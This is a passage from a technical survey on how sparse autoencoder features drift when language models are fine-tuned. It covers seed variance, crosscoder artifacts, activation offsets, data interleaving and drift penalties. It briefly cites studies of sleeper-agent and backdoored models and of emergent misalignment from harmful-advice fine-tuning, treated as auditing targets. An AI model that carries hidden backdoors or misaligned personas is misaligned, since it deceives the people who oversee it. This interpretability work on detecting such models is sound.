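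Part of the disagreement may be harmless. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the others. The features that almost never reappeared fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as parts of words. Removing four times as many of these unstable features still hurt reconstruction much less than removing stable ones. As a group, the unstable features covered nearly the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs seem to divide the same region of activation space in different ways. Tracking only stable features, or whole subspaces, would make drift measurements more reliable, but it could miss the rare features that matter most to an auditor.

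Much higher agreement between seeds often means that the SAEs had the same starting point. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) retrained SAEs for PaliGemma 2, a vision-language model, with a new seed and data order. Features with the same index had an average cosine similarity of 0.93, and only 0.44% had a better match elsewhere in the dictionary. The indices would not match this well unless both runs had started from the same dictionary.

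Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, demonstrated the effect for archetypal SAEs, which earlier work had presented as stable across seeds. The earlier experiments had started every run from the same dictionary, and the stability advantage disappeared when they removed this shared start. Agreement between runs with a shared start is still a useful measure of retraining noise, but it does not show that an independent SAE would find the same features.

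In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on pooled activations from a base model and all its reinforcement-learning checkpoints, then froze it. This avoided retraining the SAE and matching features between dictionaries. Unlike an SAE trained only on the old model, this one can learn directions that appear during fine-tuning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, most of the substantial change was in about ten features, mainly in late layers. The features that grew stronger concerned formatting and the layout of reasoning steps. Training the SAE with another seed could still produce a different dictionary, so it would be worth checking whether these features recur.

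### Fine-tuning runs differ among themselves

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured how much of a change in activations would recur if someone repeated the fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with LoRA for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calling, using several seeds. They then ran frozen base-model SAEs at layers 14 and 22 on 500 pretraining texts. For each feature $i$ at the earlier layer and $j$ at the later one, they averaged the product of the two activations, after dropping the smallest products for each text. They kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model and compared the resulting sets $E$:

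$$D(M, M') = 1 - \frac{|E(M) \cap E(M')|}{|E(M) \cup E(M')|} .$$

The fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 away from the base model, and reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 away from each other. So fine-tuning replaced roughly 300 of the 10,000 pairs, while two reruns differed in about 180. With a single run, a researcher would have attributed all 300 replacements to the training task.

The change still exceeded the variation between reruns, by 17.8 standard deviations on average. Chen and colleagues warn against turning this into a tiny p-value, because the six distances between reruns come from only four models. If fine-tuning changed nothing beyond what a rerun would, the base model would be like one more run, and each of the $k+1$ models would be equally likely to differ most from the rest. The p-value from $k$ reruns therefore can't fall below $1/(k+1)$, however large the effect. Four reruns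 give 1/5 at best, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. They later ran 20, and all of them passed.

Two other training methods gave no clear result. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, produced runs that were about as far from the base model as from one another. The same was true of a light form of reinforcement learning, which had improved the model's accuracy on its task. Chen and colleagues call these results non-detections and do not conclude that nothing changed.

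That caution is justified because all the runs start from the base model. If two runs replaced entirely different pairs, the distance between them would be about twice the distance from either one to the base. Equal distances therefore suggest that the runs shared roughly half of their changes, and the same arithmetic gives about 70% for supervised fine-tuning. The shared changes may not be meaningful, though, since pairs near the cut-off for the top 10,000 might drop out under any disturbance.

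Recomputing the same pairs on a different type of GPU also changed the result, by about as much as a new seed did. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen and colleagues mixed GPU types and found that DPO's effect grew with training. They withdrew that finding after repeating the analysis on one type of GPU.

Even a reproducible change in this measure is weak evidence about what features mean. A random dictionary detected the effect of supervised fine-tuning as well as the trained SAE did, at least when the reinforcement-learning runs were used to estimate noise. The activations had clearly moved, but showing that particular features changed roles requires separate evidence. The researchers tested the changed pairs causally and found no consistent sign that the model's mechanism had changed.

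### How crosscoders invent exclusive features

When researchers train a crosscoder, both models read the same text, and each feature has a single strength $f_i$ per token but a separate decoder direction for each model. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the usual loss for models $A$ and $B$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{m \in \{A,B\}} \|x^m - \hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big)\Big].$$

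If a feature's direction for the base model has almost no length, the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the sparsity penalty can cause this appearance even when both models have the concept. Early work had taken such features to be concepts that fine-tuning created.

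**Complete shrinkage.** The penalty charges for the length of each direction. Consider a concept that contributes $a f$ to a model's activation along one direction, and suppose that no other feature overlaps with it. With the strengths $f$ fixed, the best length for that model's decoder direction is

$$\max\!\left(0,\; a - \frac{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[f]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[f^2]}\right).$$

If the subtracted term is 0.3, a concept with $a = 1$ in the chat model and $a = 0.25$ in the base model gets lengths of 0.7 and 0. The concept is weaker in the base model, but the crosscoder shows it as missing.

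The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with one feature for the chat model and other features for the base model, which is called **latent decoupling**. If the two versions fire equally strongly, the penalty is the same as for a single shared feature, so nothing discourages the duplication. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

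To detect these errors, they took each chat-only feature and looked for the multiple of it that best explained the base model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\| \beta f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{chat}} - x^{\text{base}} \big\|^2 .$$

Dividing this by the same quantity for the chat model gives a ratio near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for one equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base activation and on the reconstruction error shows which of the two problems occurred.

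They also replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't penalize length. It also discourages duplication, because two features for one concept take up two of the limited slots for active features.

On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the crosscoder with the penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test, while most of those from the BatchTopK version passed. The features that passed included ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own experiences and several kinds of refusal. About 40% fired mainly on the markers between conversation turns.

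The surviving features also affected the chat model's output. Minder and colleagues fed base activations into the chat model's later layers, added selected features and measured how much of the gap to the chat model's predictions this closed. Among the features with the largest difference in length, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine tokens of a reply, compared with 6% for the bottom half. Over whole replies, the full dictionary closed only 59%. The part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so the dictionary missed much of what chat tuning had changed.

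Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe another distortion. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so the crosscoder learns an exclusive feature only if it fires more often, and many exclusive features mix unrelated meanings. Forcing about 10,000 of 250,000 features to be shared, and giving those a much lower sparsity penalty, made most of the exclusive features interpretable. In a comparison with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to its trained behaviour. The crosscoder still found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in both models, which the researchers could not fully explain.

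*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each model, so these features are exclusive by design and can't be partly shared. Finding a concept in one model's reserved features does not prove that the other model lacks it, because the other model's own features may also represent it.

### Does fine-tuning create new features?

The corrected results show that chat models contain components that are absent, or much weaker, in the base model on the same text, but not that fine-tuning created those components. Suppose a base model has a refusal feature that fires when a story character refuses a request. If chat tuning makes it fire when a user asks for something harmful, the crosscoder needs a chat-only feature for those tokens. Minder and colleagues say their method cannot distinguish new features from old ones with shifted activation patterns.

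A simulation by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also supports this. They gave two artificial models the same pool of features but made some of them rarely fire in both models at once. The crosscoder labelled those features as exclusive to one model or the other, with similar numbers for each. This matches the unexplained symmetry in real models and would fit the hypothesis of Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning mostly reuses old features in new contexts.

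Du and colleagues found that adding the amplified directions to the base model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. Accuracy changed much less when the format was ignored. The base model could therefore already turn these directions into the trained behaviour, but they were so close to the output that adding them may only have made certain tokens more likely. A more direct test of whether a direction is new would be to search widely for text that activates it in the base model. Finding such text would show that the direction is not new, while failing to find any would be weaker evidence that it is.

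### Training on the difference

Researchers can also train an SAE on the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) compares this approach with crosscoders on a small model, where the crosscoder takes 1,920 numbers per token as input and the difference SAE takes 960. Subtraction cancels whatever is identical in both models, so the SAE doesn't need to learn which features are shared.

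*SAE on activation differences* reports a two-week project that trained an SAE on the differences between the activations of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Subtracting one feature removed role-play from the chat model's answers, and adding another made it express uncertainty even when a question had a definite answer. The authors call the findings preliminary. The method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has grown stronger, because both produce a difference along some direction. The dictionary also still depends on the random seed.

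### Controls for a drift measurement

| Source of false drift | Does a frozen SAE avoid it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining moves features | Yes | Retrain on the unchanged model and subtract the movement |
| The dictionary depends on the seed | Only in part: features keep their numbers, but another SAE might show different drift | Repeat with independently trained SAEs and check that matched features fire on the same tokens |
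| Fine-tuning runs differ | No | Repeat the fine-tuning with new seeds and analyse every model on the same type of GPU |
| A sparsity penalty makes shared features look exclusive | Yes, but a frozen SAE may have no direction for a new concept | Use a BatchTopK crosscoder and test each exclusive feature against the base activations |
| Small shifts push features across their thresholds | No | Move the old activations the same distance in random directions and count how many features change |

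Chopra argues that with a frozen SAE, any change in feature activations must reflect a genuine shift in the model's representation. The model's activations must indeed have changed, but the change may be specific to one run, or so small that it affects only features near their thresholds. Repeating a short LoRA run takes little compute compared with training a large SAE, so even a study that relies on a single public SAE can usually measure the variation between runs.

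## Interleaving general data during fine-tuning

Repeated runs and other controls only measure feature drift. The simplest way to try to reduce it is interleaving, which means mixing general text, such as web pages like those used in pretraining, into the fine-tuning data. Developers usually do this to stop a language model from losing its general abilities. It might also keep an old SAE usable, because fine-tuning on narrow data alone can shift the model's activations on all text, including text unrelated to the task.

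### Why narrow data rewards a constant signal

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on documents about baking cakes. Words such as "oven" and "vanilla" are more common there than in ordinary text, so making them more likely everywhere lowers the model's loss. The model can learn to do this by adding the same vector to the residual stream at every token, which later layers turn into higher probabilities for baking words. It could also learn to add the vector only where the text is about baking. Both solutions work equally well on the training data, because all of it is about baking, but adding the vector everywhere doesn't require the model to detect the topic.

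General text breaks this tie. A preference for baking words makes a page about tax law harder to predict, so the constant signal now raises the loss, while the topic-dependent one does not. If $\lambda$ is the weight on general text, the mixed loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{task}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{gen}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

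When the developer shuffles $N_{\text{task}}$ task samples together with $N_{\text{gen}}$ general samples of similar length, $\lambda$ is $N_{\text{gen}}/N_{\text{task}}$. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an objective of this form with equal weights as the ideal for fine-tuning.

A small $\lambda$ may be enough if the model can learn the topic-dependent signal, because that solution is as good as a constant signal on task text and better on general text for any $\lambda$ above zero. A small model may still struggle to learn it. If the model could learn only a constant signal, general text would merely shorten it. Suppose the task loss is lowest at an offset of length $c_0$, the general loss is lowest at zero, and the two losses curve equally. The mixed loss is then lowest at $c_0/(1+\lambda)$, so one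 general sample for every ten task samples would shorten the offset by only 9%.

Chen, Zhu and Wang propose a different mechanism, based on a toy model of how networks fit many features into few dimensions. Narrow data makes the task's features fire together far more often than they did in pretraining. Interference among them then adds more to the loss, growing roughly with the square of their number, and merging their directions into one can give the lowest loss. If two perpendicular features merge completely, an input containing only the first activates both original directions at half strength. An SAE trained before fine-tuning would then read the first feature at half strength and might wrongly detect the second. General text counteracts the merging because it contains the two concepts separately.

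### What the mixed loss leaves free

If the general text comes from a distribution $q$, the second term of the mixed loss (without its weight) equals

$$H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of the text and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's predictions are from $q$. The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so this term constrains only the model's outputs, and only on general text. It doesn't directly constrain the activations that an SAE reads.

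The training loss can therefore fail to penalise internal changes. For example, fine-tuning could rotate the residual stream at the SAE's layer and change the later layers to undo the rotation. The model's outputs would stay the same on every text, but the old encoder rows would point in the wrong directions. The later layers are unlikely to compensate completely, but smaller changes of this kind may barely increase the loss.

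Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, derive which weight changes are cheap when the aim is to keep the old model's outputs. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to the old weights $\theta_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\theta_0+\Delta\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ records how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in weight space. A change along a direction with almost no sensitivity costs almost nothing, even if it moves the activations a long way.

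The general term also does not prevent changes on task text, where activations move most. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their originals at four points in each user prompt. Fine-tuning moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the fine-tuning domain as on neutral ones. Interleaving therefore acts most directly on text where the shift is already smaller. Someone auditing a medical model, however, will mostly run it on medical questions, where the shift is larger.

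The same study measured how well autoencoders built for the original models reconstructed the shifted activations. Unlike SAEs, these autoencoders encode an activation as text. A large shift did not always harm reconstruction much. Gemma 3 27B's activations shifted considerably on in-domain prompts, but explained variance fell by only 0.045. Llama 3.3 70B lost at least 2.8 times as much explained variance per unit of shift as any other model. Even if interleaving halved the shift, the benefit to an old autoencoder would depend on the model.

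### The offset after narrow fine-tuning

The best evidence for a constant signal comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. (Minder and Dumas also led the work on false exclusive features in crosscoders.) They examined 33 narrowly tuned models, built on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning data | Models |
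|---|---|
| Synthetic documents asserting false facts | 20 |
| Harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports | 6 |
| A guessing game in which the model hides a word | 6 |
| Number sequences that instil a love of cats | 1 |

They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of pretraining text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference between the two activations at each of the first five token positions $j$:

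$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{gen}}}\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big].$$

Differences that vary from text to text largely cancel in this average, leaving an offset. To interpret the offset, they replaced an activation in an unrelated prompt with a rescaled copy of it and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. At the most informative position, 20 to 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the training topic. For a Gemma 3 1B model trained on false baking tips, the top token was "Culinary".

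They also added the offset to the activations at every token while the fine-tuned model answered ordinary requests, and the answers closely resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, the baking model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by beginning a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

To check that they were not reading too much into the tokens, Minder and colleagues gave the activation results to an agent based on GPT-5 and let it send five prompts to the models. The agent identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

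Minder and colleagues also found the trace beyond the first five tokens, at positions up to 128, although later positions were generally less informative and the best position varied between models. The offset is therefore only roughly constant. They also compared some fine-tuned chat models with the pretrained base models underlying the chat versions. The agent did about as well as before, even though this difference includes all of chat tuning. Full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA, and in a fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B the topic was readable from the average activation without subtracting the original model's.

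This offset decodes to baking words, so it would probably lower the effective thresholds of baking features in a frozen SAE. Those features might then fire at the start of unrelated web pages. Minder and colleagues did not run an SAE on the models, so they did not test this.

### Does the offset help the model?

If the offset is a form of overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on general text. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the part of each tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the original activation:

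$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

They did this at every token, using three models that had each learned three sets of false facts. For comparison, they repeated the test with 64 other directions, each the difference between two activations of the original model at random positions in chat data. These directions are a fairer control than random vectors, to which later layers may hardly respond.

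| Model | Loss on fine-tuning data after replacement | Loss on general text after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rises | Falls |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Rises | Falls |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rises | Rises slightly, about as much as with the control directions |

The results for the first two models fit the overfitting explanation. Gemma is the exception, which Minder and colleagues attribute to how far its activations had moved. After such a large shift, they argue, restoring old values along any direction disrupts the model. Gemma's result on general text is therefore not evidence for or against overfitting.

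The test also removes more than a constant offset, because restoring the original value at every token undoes any topic-dependent change along the same direction. Losing that change could partly explain the higher loss on fine-tuning data. Subtracting a fixed vector at every token would isolate the effect of the offset.

### Broader fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace after chat tuning. They compared the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the results were close to the baselines. The one exception was seven Chinese tokens at a single position in Qwen, with meanings such as "under the condition". Three vision-language models tuned on biomedical, food or satellite images showed weak traces, but in some cases the agent could still identify the training from them.

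This fits the explanation, because the samples in broad training data have less in common. But the method detects words related to a topic, and chat tuning has no single topic, so it could miss an offset that marks, say, the style of an assistant's reply. The researchers also used a public dataset because they didn't have the real chat-tuning data. The result shows that chat tuning leaves no easily readable topic, but it doesn't rule out an offset.

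### Mixing web text into the training data

Minder and colleagues tested the remedy by retraining the three small models on the same false facts. They kept 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and added samples from C4, a large collection of web text, up to a ratio of 1:2.

Even 4,000 C4 samples, a ratio of 1:0.1, greatly weakened the trace. At 1:1, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 in any setting, meaning that they recognised the rough topic at best. At 1:2, steering with the offset had almost no effect on any of the three models, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B. The large effect of so little general text is easier to explain if the model switches to a topic-dependent signal than if it only shrinks a constant one.

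In Llama 3.2 1B, interleaving general data at 1:0.1 reduced the trace to the baseline, but the model also learned the false facts less well, judging by a score that combines multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of true and false accounts. The other two models lost much less. Training Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the model's learning of the facts, so part of the improvement in Llama may reflect less learning. A fair comparison would use models that had learned the facts equally well.

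*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) shows that general data need not hurt performance on the target task. Kotha and Liang trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, 4 million of them from the target domain. Replaying general data during fine-tuning made the target data up to 1.87 times as efficient. Replay helped more when pretraining had included less of the target data. In models with 8 billion parameters, it improved web navigation by 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%. The false-fact models may differ because their training contradicts what the model has already learned.

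Minder and colleagues also mixed ordinary chat data into the harmful advice used to produce emergent misalignment. The readable offset shrank but did not disappear, and the misalignment largely remained. How misaligned a model became depended much more on the subject of the bad advice than on the mixing. These mixed models could help in interpreting persona features. If a persona feature rose as much in them as in models trained without the chat data, the readable offset would be an unlikely cause of the rise.

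Blocking the offset directly worked less well. Throughout fine-tuning, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations' components along the five average differences at the layer where they had measured the offset. This reduced the trace only modestly and made the training harder for the agent to identify in just one of the three models. Training may have encoded the same signal in other directions.

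### How much of the offset remains

These results don't show how much shorter the offset became. Minder and colleagues rescaled the offset relative to the length of a typical activation before steering with it or decoding it into tokens, so a long offset and a short one in the same direction would look alike. The tests show that the offset's direction reveals less about the training topic, but the offset's effect on an SAE also depends on its length.

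Repeating the causal test on the 1:2 models gives some indirect evidence about size. Replacing the offset's component raised the loss on fine-tuning data about half as much as before. It also slightly raised the loss on general text, whereas it had lowered that loss for two of the ordinary models. Minder and colleagues suggest that the offset now partly reflects general text, so removing it raises the loss there too.

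If so, some of the remaining offset helps the model predict web pages, and the mixed loss does not penalize it. An old SAE could still misfire, perhaps in features for website menus or advertising rather than baking. The 1:2 models also trained for three times as many steps, which took them further from the original. Interleaving may therefore remove a misleading signal about the task while moving the activations further overall.

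### Choosing the general text

The general term pulls the model towards whatever text the developer adds. Only if the text comes from the old model itself is this the same as staying close to the old model. With $q = p_{\theta_0}$, the KL term is zero at the old weights, and so is its expected gradient, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z)\big]_{\theta=\theta_0} = \nabla_\theta \sum_z p_\theta(z)\,\Big|_{\theta=\theta_0} = 0 .$$

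A model's output probabilities always sum to one, so training on text sampled from the model itself gives an average gradient of zero. Pretraining text is close to what a base model would generate. A chat model writes quite differently from the average web page, so training it on C4 pushes its weights in a new direction.

As expected, *InstructReplay* (2026) found that chat models learning new facts kept their general abilities best when the extra data consisted of the model's own earlier replies. With ready-made answers from a dataset, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 points for the model's own replies. Training on the dataset answers didn't change the length of the model's replies, so a change in length doesn't explain the loss. Text that the model generated outside the chat format also protected its general abilities less well.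 Even with replay, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.35 points on average and by 4.56 in the worst case.

A model's own replies might suit the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for chat models particularly well, because those SAEs learned their thresholds partly on such replies.

Results from Jung and colleagues suggest how badly an unsuitable choice can turn out. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B on about 15% of a set of 20,000 programming instructions, selected by one of several methods. These included DSIR, which selects examples by overlap in wording with the target task, LESS, which uses similarity of gradients, and Prismatic, which uses diversity. In some runs they also mixed in examples from StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, which made up 10 or 20% of the training budget. They measured the KL divergence from the original model on other StereoSet examples, and the gain in the share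 of programming problems solved at the first attempt.

| Selection method | KL, no replay | KL, 10% | KL, 20% | Gain, no replay | Gain, 10% | Gain, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | 0.0110 | 0.0190 | 0.0223 | 12.2 points | 5.2 points | 4.3 points |
| LESS | 0.0098 | 0.0152 | 0.0181 | 11.6 points | 2.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Prismatic | 0.0129 | 0.0197 | 0.0230 | 11.8 points | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

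With 10% replay, the outputs moved over 50% further from the original model than without replay, and with 20% they moved further still. The gain in programming also fell sharply. Developers would want the opposite from replay, but the replay data explains at least the larger shift in outputs. StereoSet is narrow, and Jung and colleagues used equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, whereas the original model preferred the stereotypical version in 64.9% of cases. Training on a balanced set teaches the model to change that preference. The experiment provides little evidence about mixing in broad web text.

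Jung and colleagues used these runs as baselines for their own method, which selects task examples whose gradients avoid the directions where $F$ is large. Their method had a KL of 0.0127 without replay, lower than every replay run. But DSIR and LESS had even lower KL without replay, so the comparison mainly shows that this form of replay was harmful on this measure.

A developer could add task data to pretraining instead of adding general data to fine-tuning, though few people who download a model can do this. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses this approach in a simplified linear model. When pretrained on a mixture of general and task data, the model learns specialised features that it does not learn without the task data. Under idealised conditions, a component with zero strength at the start of fine-tuning stays at zero. An SAE trained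 on a model pretrained on the mixture could therefore include the specialised features from the start.

### Rare features need much more text

A constant offset affects every general token, so even a small amount of general text provides plenty of evidence against it. A change to one feature's concept raises the general loss only where that concept matters. Chen, Zhu and Wang make a similar point about data mixtures: a feature that never fires on the added text gets no direct protection from it. If a feature fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and firings are independent, seeing it at least once with probability $1-\delta$ requires about

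$$N \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{p}$$

tokens. For a feature that fires on one token in a million, a 95% chance of a single firing takes 3 million tokens.

If the C4 samples of Minder and colleagues were about as long as their synthetic documents, the 1:0.1 mixture contained about 2 million general tokens and the 1:2 mixture about 40 million. The table shows the chance that a rare feature never fires on them:

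| Feature fires on | Never fires at 1:0.1 | Never fires at 1:2 |
|---|---|---|
| One token in a million | 14% | Almost 0% |
| One token in 10 million | 82% | 2% |
| One token in 100 million | 98% | 67% |

The real chances are probably higher, because a rare concept tends to appear several times in one document and not at all in most others. A single firing would also hardly be enough to keep a feature calibrated. The ratio that removed most of the readable offset may therefore be far too low for the rare features that interest an auditor.

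A rare feature can survive fine-tuning even if the general data doesn't cover it. For example, fine-tuning on cake recipes may not affect a rare feature for maritime law, even if the general text never mentions ships. The features most at risk are rare ones that share weights or directions with the task's concepts. A developer who already has an SAE could look for pretraining documents on which those features fire and add them to the mixture, if the features' labels or firing patterns are reliable enough to identify such documents.

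### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have interleaved general data during fine-tuning and then tested the calibration of a frozen SAE. Minder and colleagues measured offsets and their effects on the loss, while the replay studies measured outputs or task scores. Chopra ran frozen SAEs on fine-tuned models, but with no general text in the training data.

The two designs would be easy to combine, because both used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. One could retrain it on the false baking tips in five ways, with several random seeds for each:

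| Training data | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Task documents only | Reference for ordinary narrow fine-tuning |
| Task documents and C4, at several ratios | Measures the effect of interleaving |
| Task documents only, repeated to match the total number of steps | Checks whether longer training explains the result |
| C4 only | Measures the drift that the general text causes by itself |
| Task documents and the original model's own replies | Checks whether the source of the general text matters |

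The experimenter should then run the original and retrained models on the same held-out texts: texts about baking, general texts from a source other than C4, and texts chosen to contain rare concepts. For each feature, the experimenter would compare all four aspects of calibration, from firing rate to causal effect. Low recall on the rare concepts, despite a normal firing rate on general text, would indicate that the mixture had protected only common features. The comparison should use checkpoints that have learned the false facts equally well, so that differences between them can't be explained by one having learned less.

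To test whether the offset causes most of the miscalibration, the experimenter could also measure the average activation difference on separate general text, subtract it from the task-only model's activations, and run the SAE on the result. If the features then fired about as accurately as they do in the interleaved model, removing the offset would account for most of the benefit of interleaving. If many features still misfired but worked in the interleaved model, interleaving would be preserving something more specific than the mean activation.

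## Penalising feature drift during fine-tuning

Interleaving general text constrains a model's predictions, but its activations can still change. A developer could instead constrain the features directly by running the frozen SAE on the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and adding a loss term that grows as the features change. The gradient passes through the encoder, but only the language model's weights change.

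Researchers have mostly used penalties on feature drift to stop models from forgetting earlier tasks or becoming less robust, so their evaluations measure task performance. The effect on calibration has to be judged from the changes each penalty allows.

### A limit for each feature

Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, train a language model on several tasks in a row and try to preserve what it learned from the earlier ones. They measure the mean drift of feature $i$ over the tokens $t$ in a set of texts $S$:

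$$d_i(\theta; S) = \mathbb{E}_{t \in S}\,\big| f_i(x_t^{\theta}) - f_i(x_t^{\text{ref}}) \big| .$$

Here $x_t^{\theta}$ is the current model's activation and $x_t^{\text{ref}}$ is a reference, usually the activation before any fine-tuning.

Each feature gets two scores between 0 and 1 for the current task. The plasticity score $m_i$ measures how much the task uses the feature. It is the feature's average activation on the task's data, scaled so that the most active feature scores 1, plus a contribution from the ten features with the most similar decoder directions. The stability score $p_i$ sets how strongly training should preserve the feature. If the scores are all 0 or 1, they define a plasticity set and a stability set, and the aim is to solve

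$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_i(\theta; S) \le \varepsilon_s \ \text{ if } p_i = 1, \qquad d_i(\theta; D) \ge \varepsilon_p\, m_i \ \text{ for all } i,$$

where $D$ is the task's training data. The first constraint gives each protected feature a drift budget. The second requires the features that the task uses to move by a minimum amount, which rules out a solution where nothing changes and the model learns nothing.

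To turn the constraints into a loss, Ning and colleagues give each one a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ that charges for violations, and subtract a quadratic cost $a\mu^2$ so that the multiplier stays finite. The largest possible charge is then

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0}\big[\mu(d_i - \varepsilon_s) - a\mu^2\big] = \frac{1}{4a}\max(0,\, d_i - \varepsilon_s)^2 .$$

This function is called a squared hinge. It is zero while the feature stays within its budget and grows quadratically beyond it. Treating the second constraint in the same way gives the full loss for an SAE with $M$ features:

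$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\beta}{M}\sum_i p_i \max\big(0,\, d_i(\theta;S) - \varepsilon_s\big)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{M}\sum_i \max\big(0,\, \varepsilon_p m_i - d_i(\theta;D)\big)^2 .$$

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), an older method, is a special case. It penalises the squared change in each weight, multiplied by that weight's Fisher information, with no budget and no minimum movement.

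The data-free variant, one of the method's two variants, keeps no text from earlier tasks. It sets $p_i = 1 - m_i$, so it protects the features that the current task doesn't use, and it measures their drift on the current task's text. It stores only a 197-kilobyte mask of plasticity scores per task, and uses each mask only while training on that task.

The replay variant stores the activations for 200 training sequences after each task. At every later training step, it runs the model on four stored sequences and penalises changes in every feature's pre-activation at each token. Because the penalty uses pre-activations, it also covers inactive features that move towards their thresholds. Each pre-activation may move by one standard deviation of its stored values before the penalty begins.

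*SAE-FD* introduced an earlier method, SAE feature distillation, which also stores activations for 200 samples per task but penalises any drift, however small. One term of its loss penalises the angle between old and new feature vectors, and another penalises changes in the strength of previously active features. The second term exempts previously inactive features so that later tasks can use them.

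### Forgetting and cost

Ning and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with LoRA, using frozen SAEs with 16,384 features each. They tested it on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks ranging from Python to simplifying German text, and MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks. The scores below are averages over all tasks at the end of each sequence, from three seeds. The share kept is the fraction of each task's score, measured just after training on that task, that remained at the end of the sequence.

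| Method | TRACE score | Share kept, TRACE | MedCL score | Stored per task | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 | 69% | 0.482 | Nothing | 1.70 |
| EWC | 0.524 | 90% | 0.477 | 6.5 GB | 1.80 |
| Feature penalty, data-free | 0.539 | 93% | 0.501 | 197 KB | 1.88 |
| Feature penalty, replay | 0.559 | 97% | 0.620 | 1.4 GB | 2.26 |
| SAE feature distillation | 0.565 | 96% | 0.519 | 1.4 GB | 6.54 |

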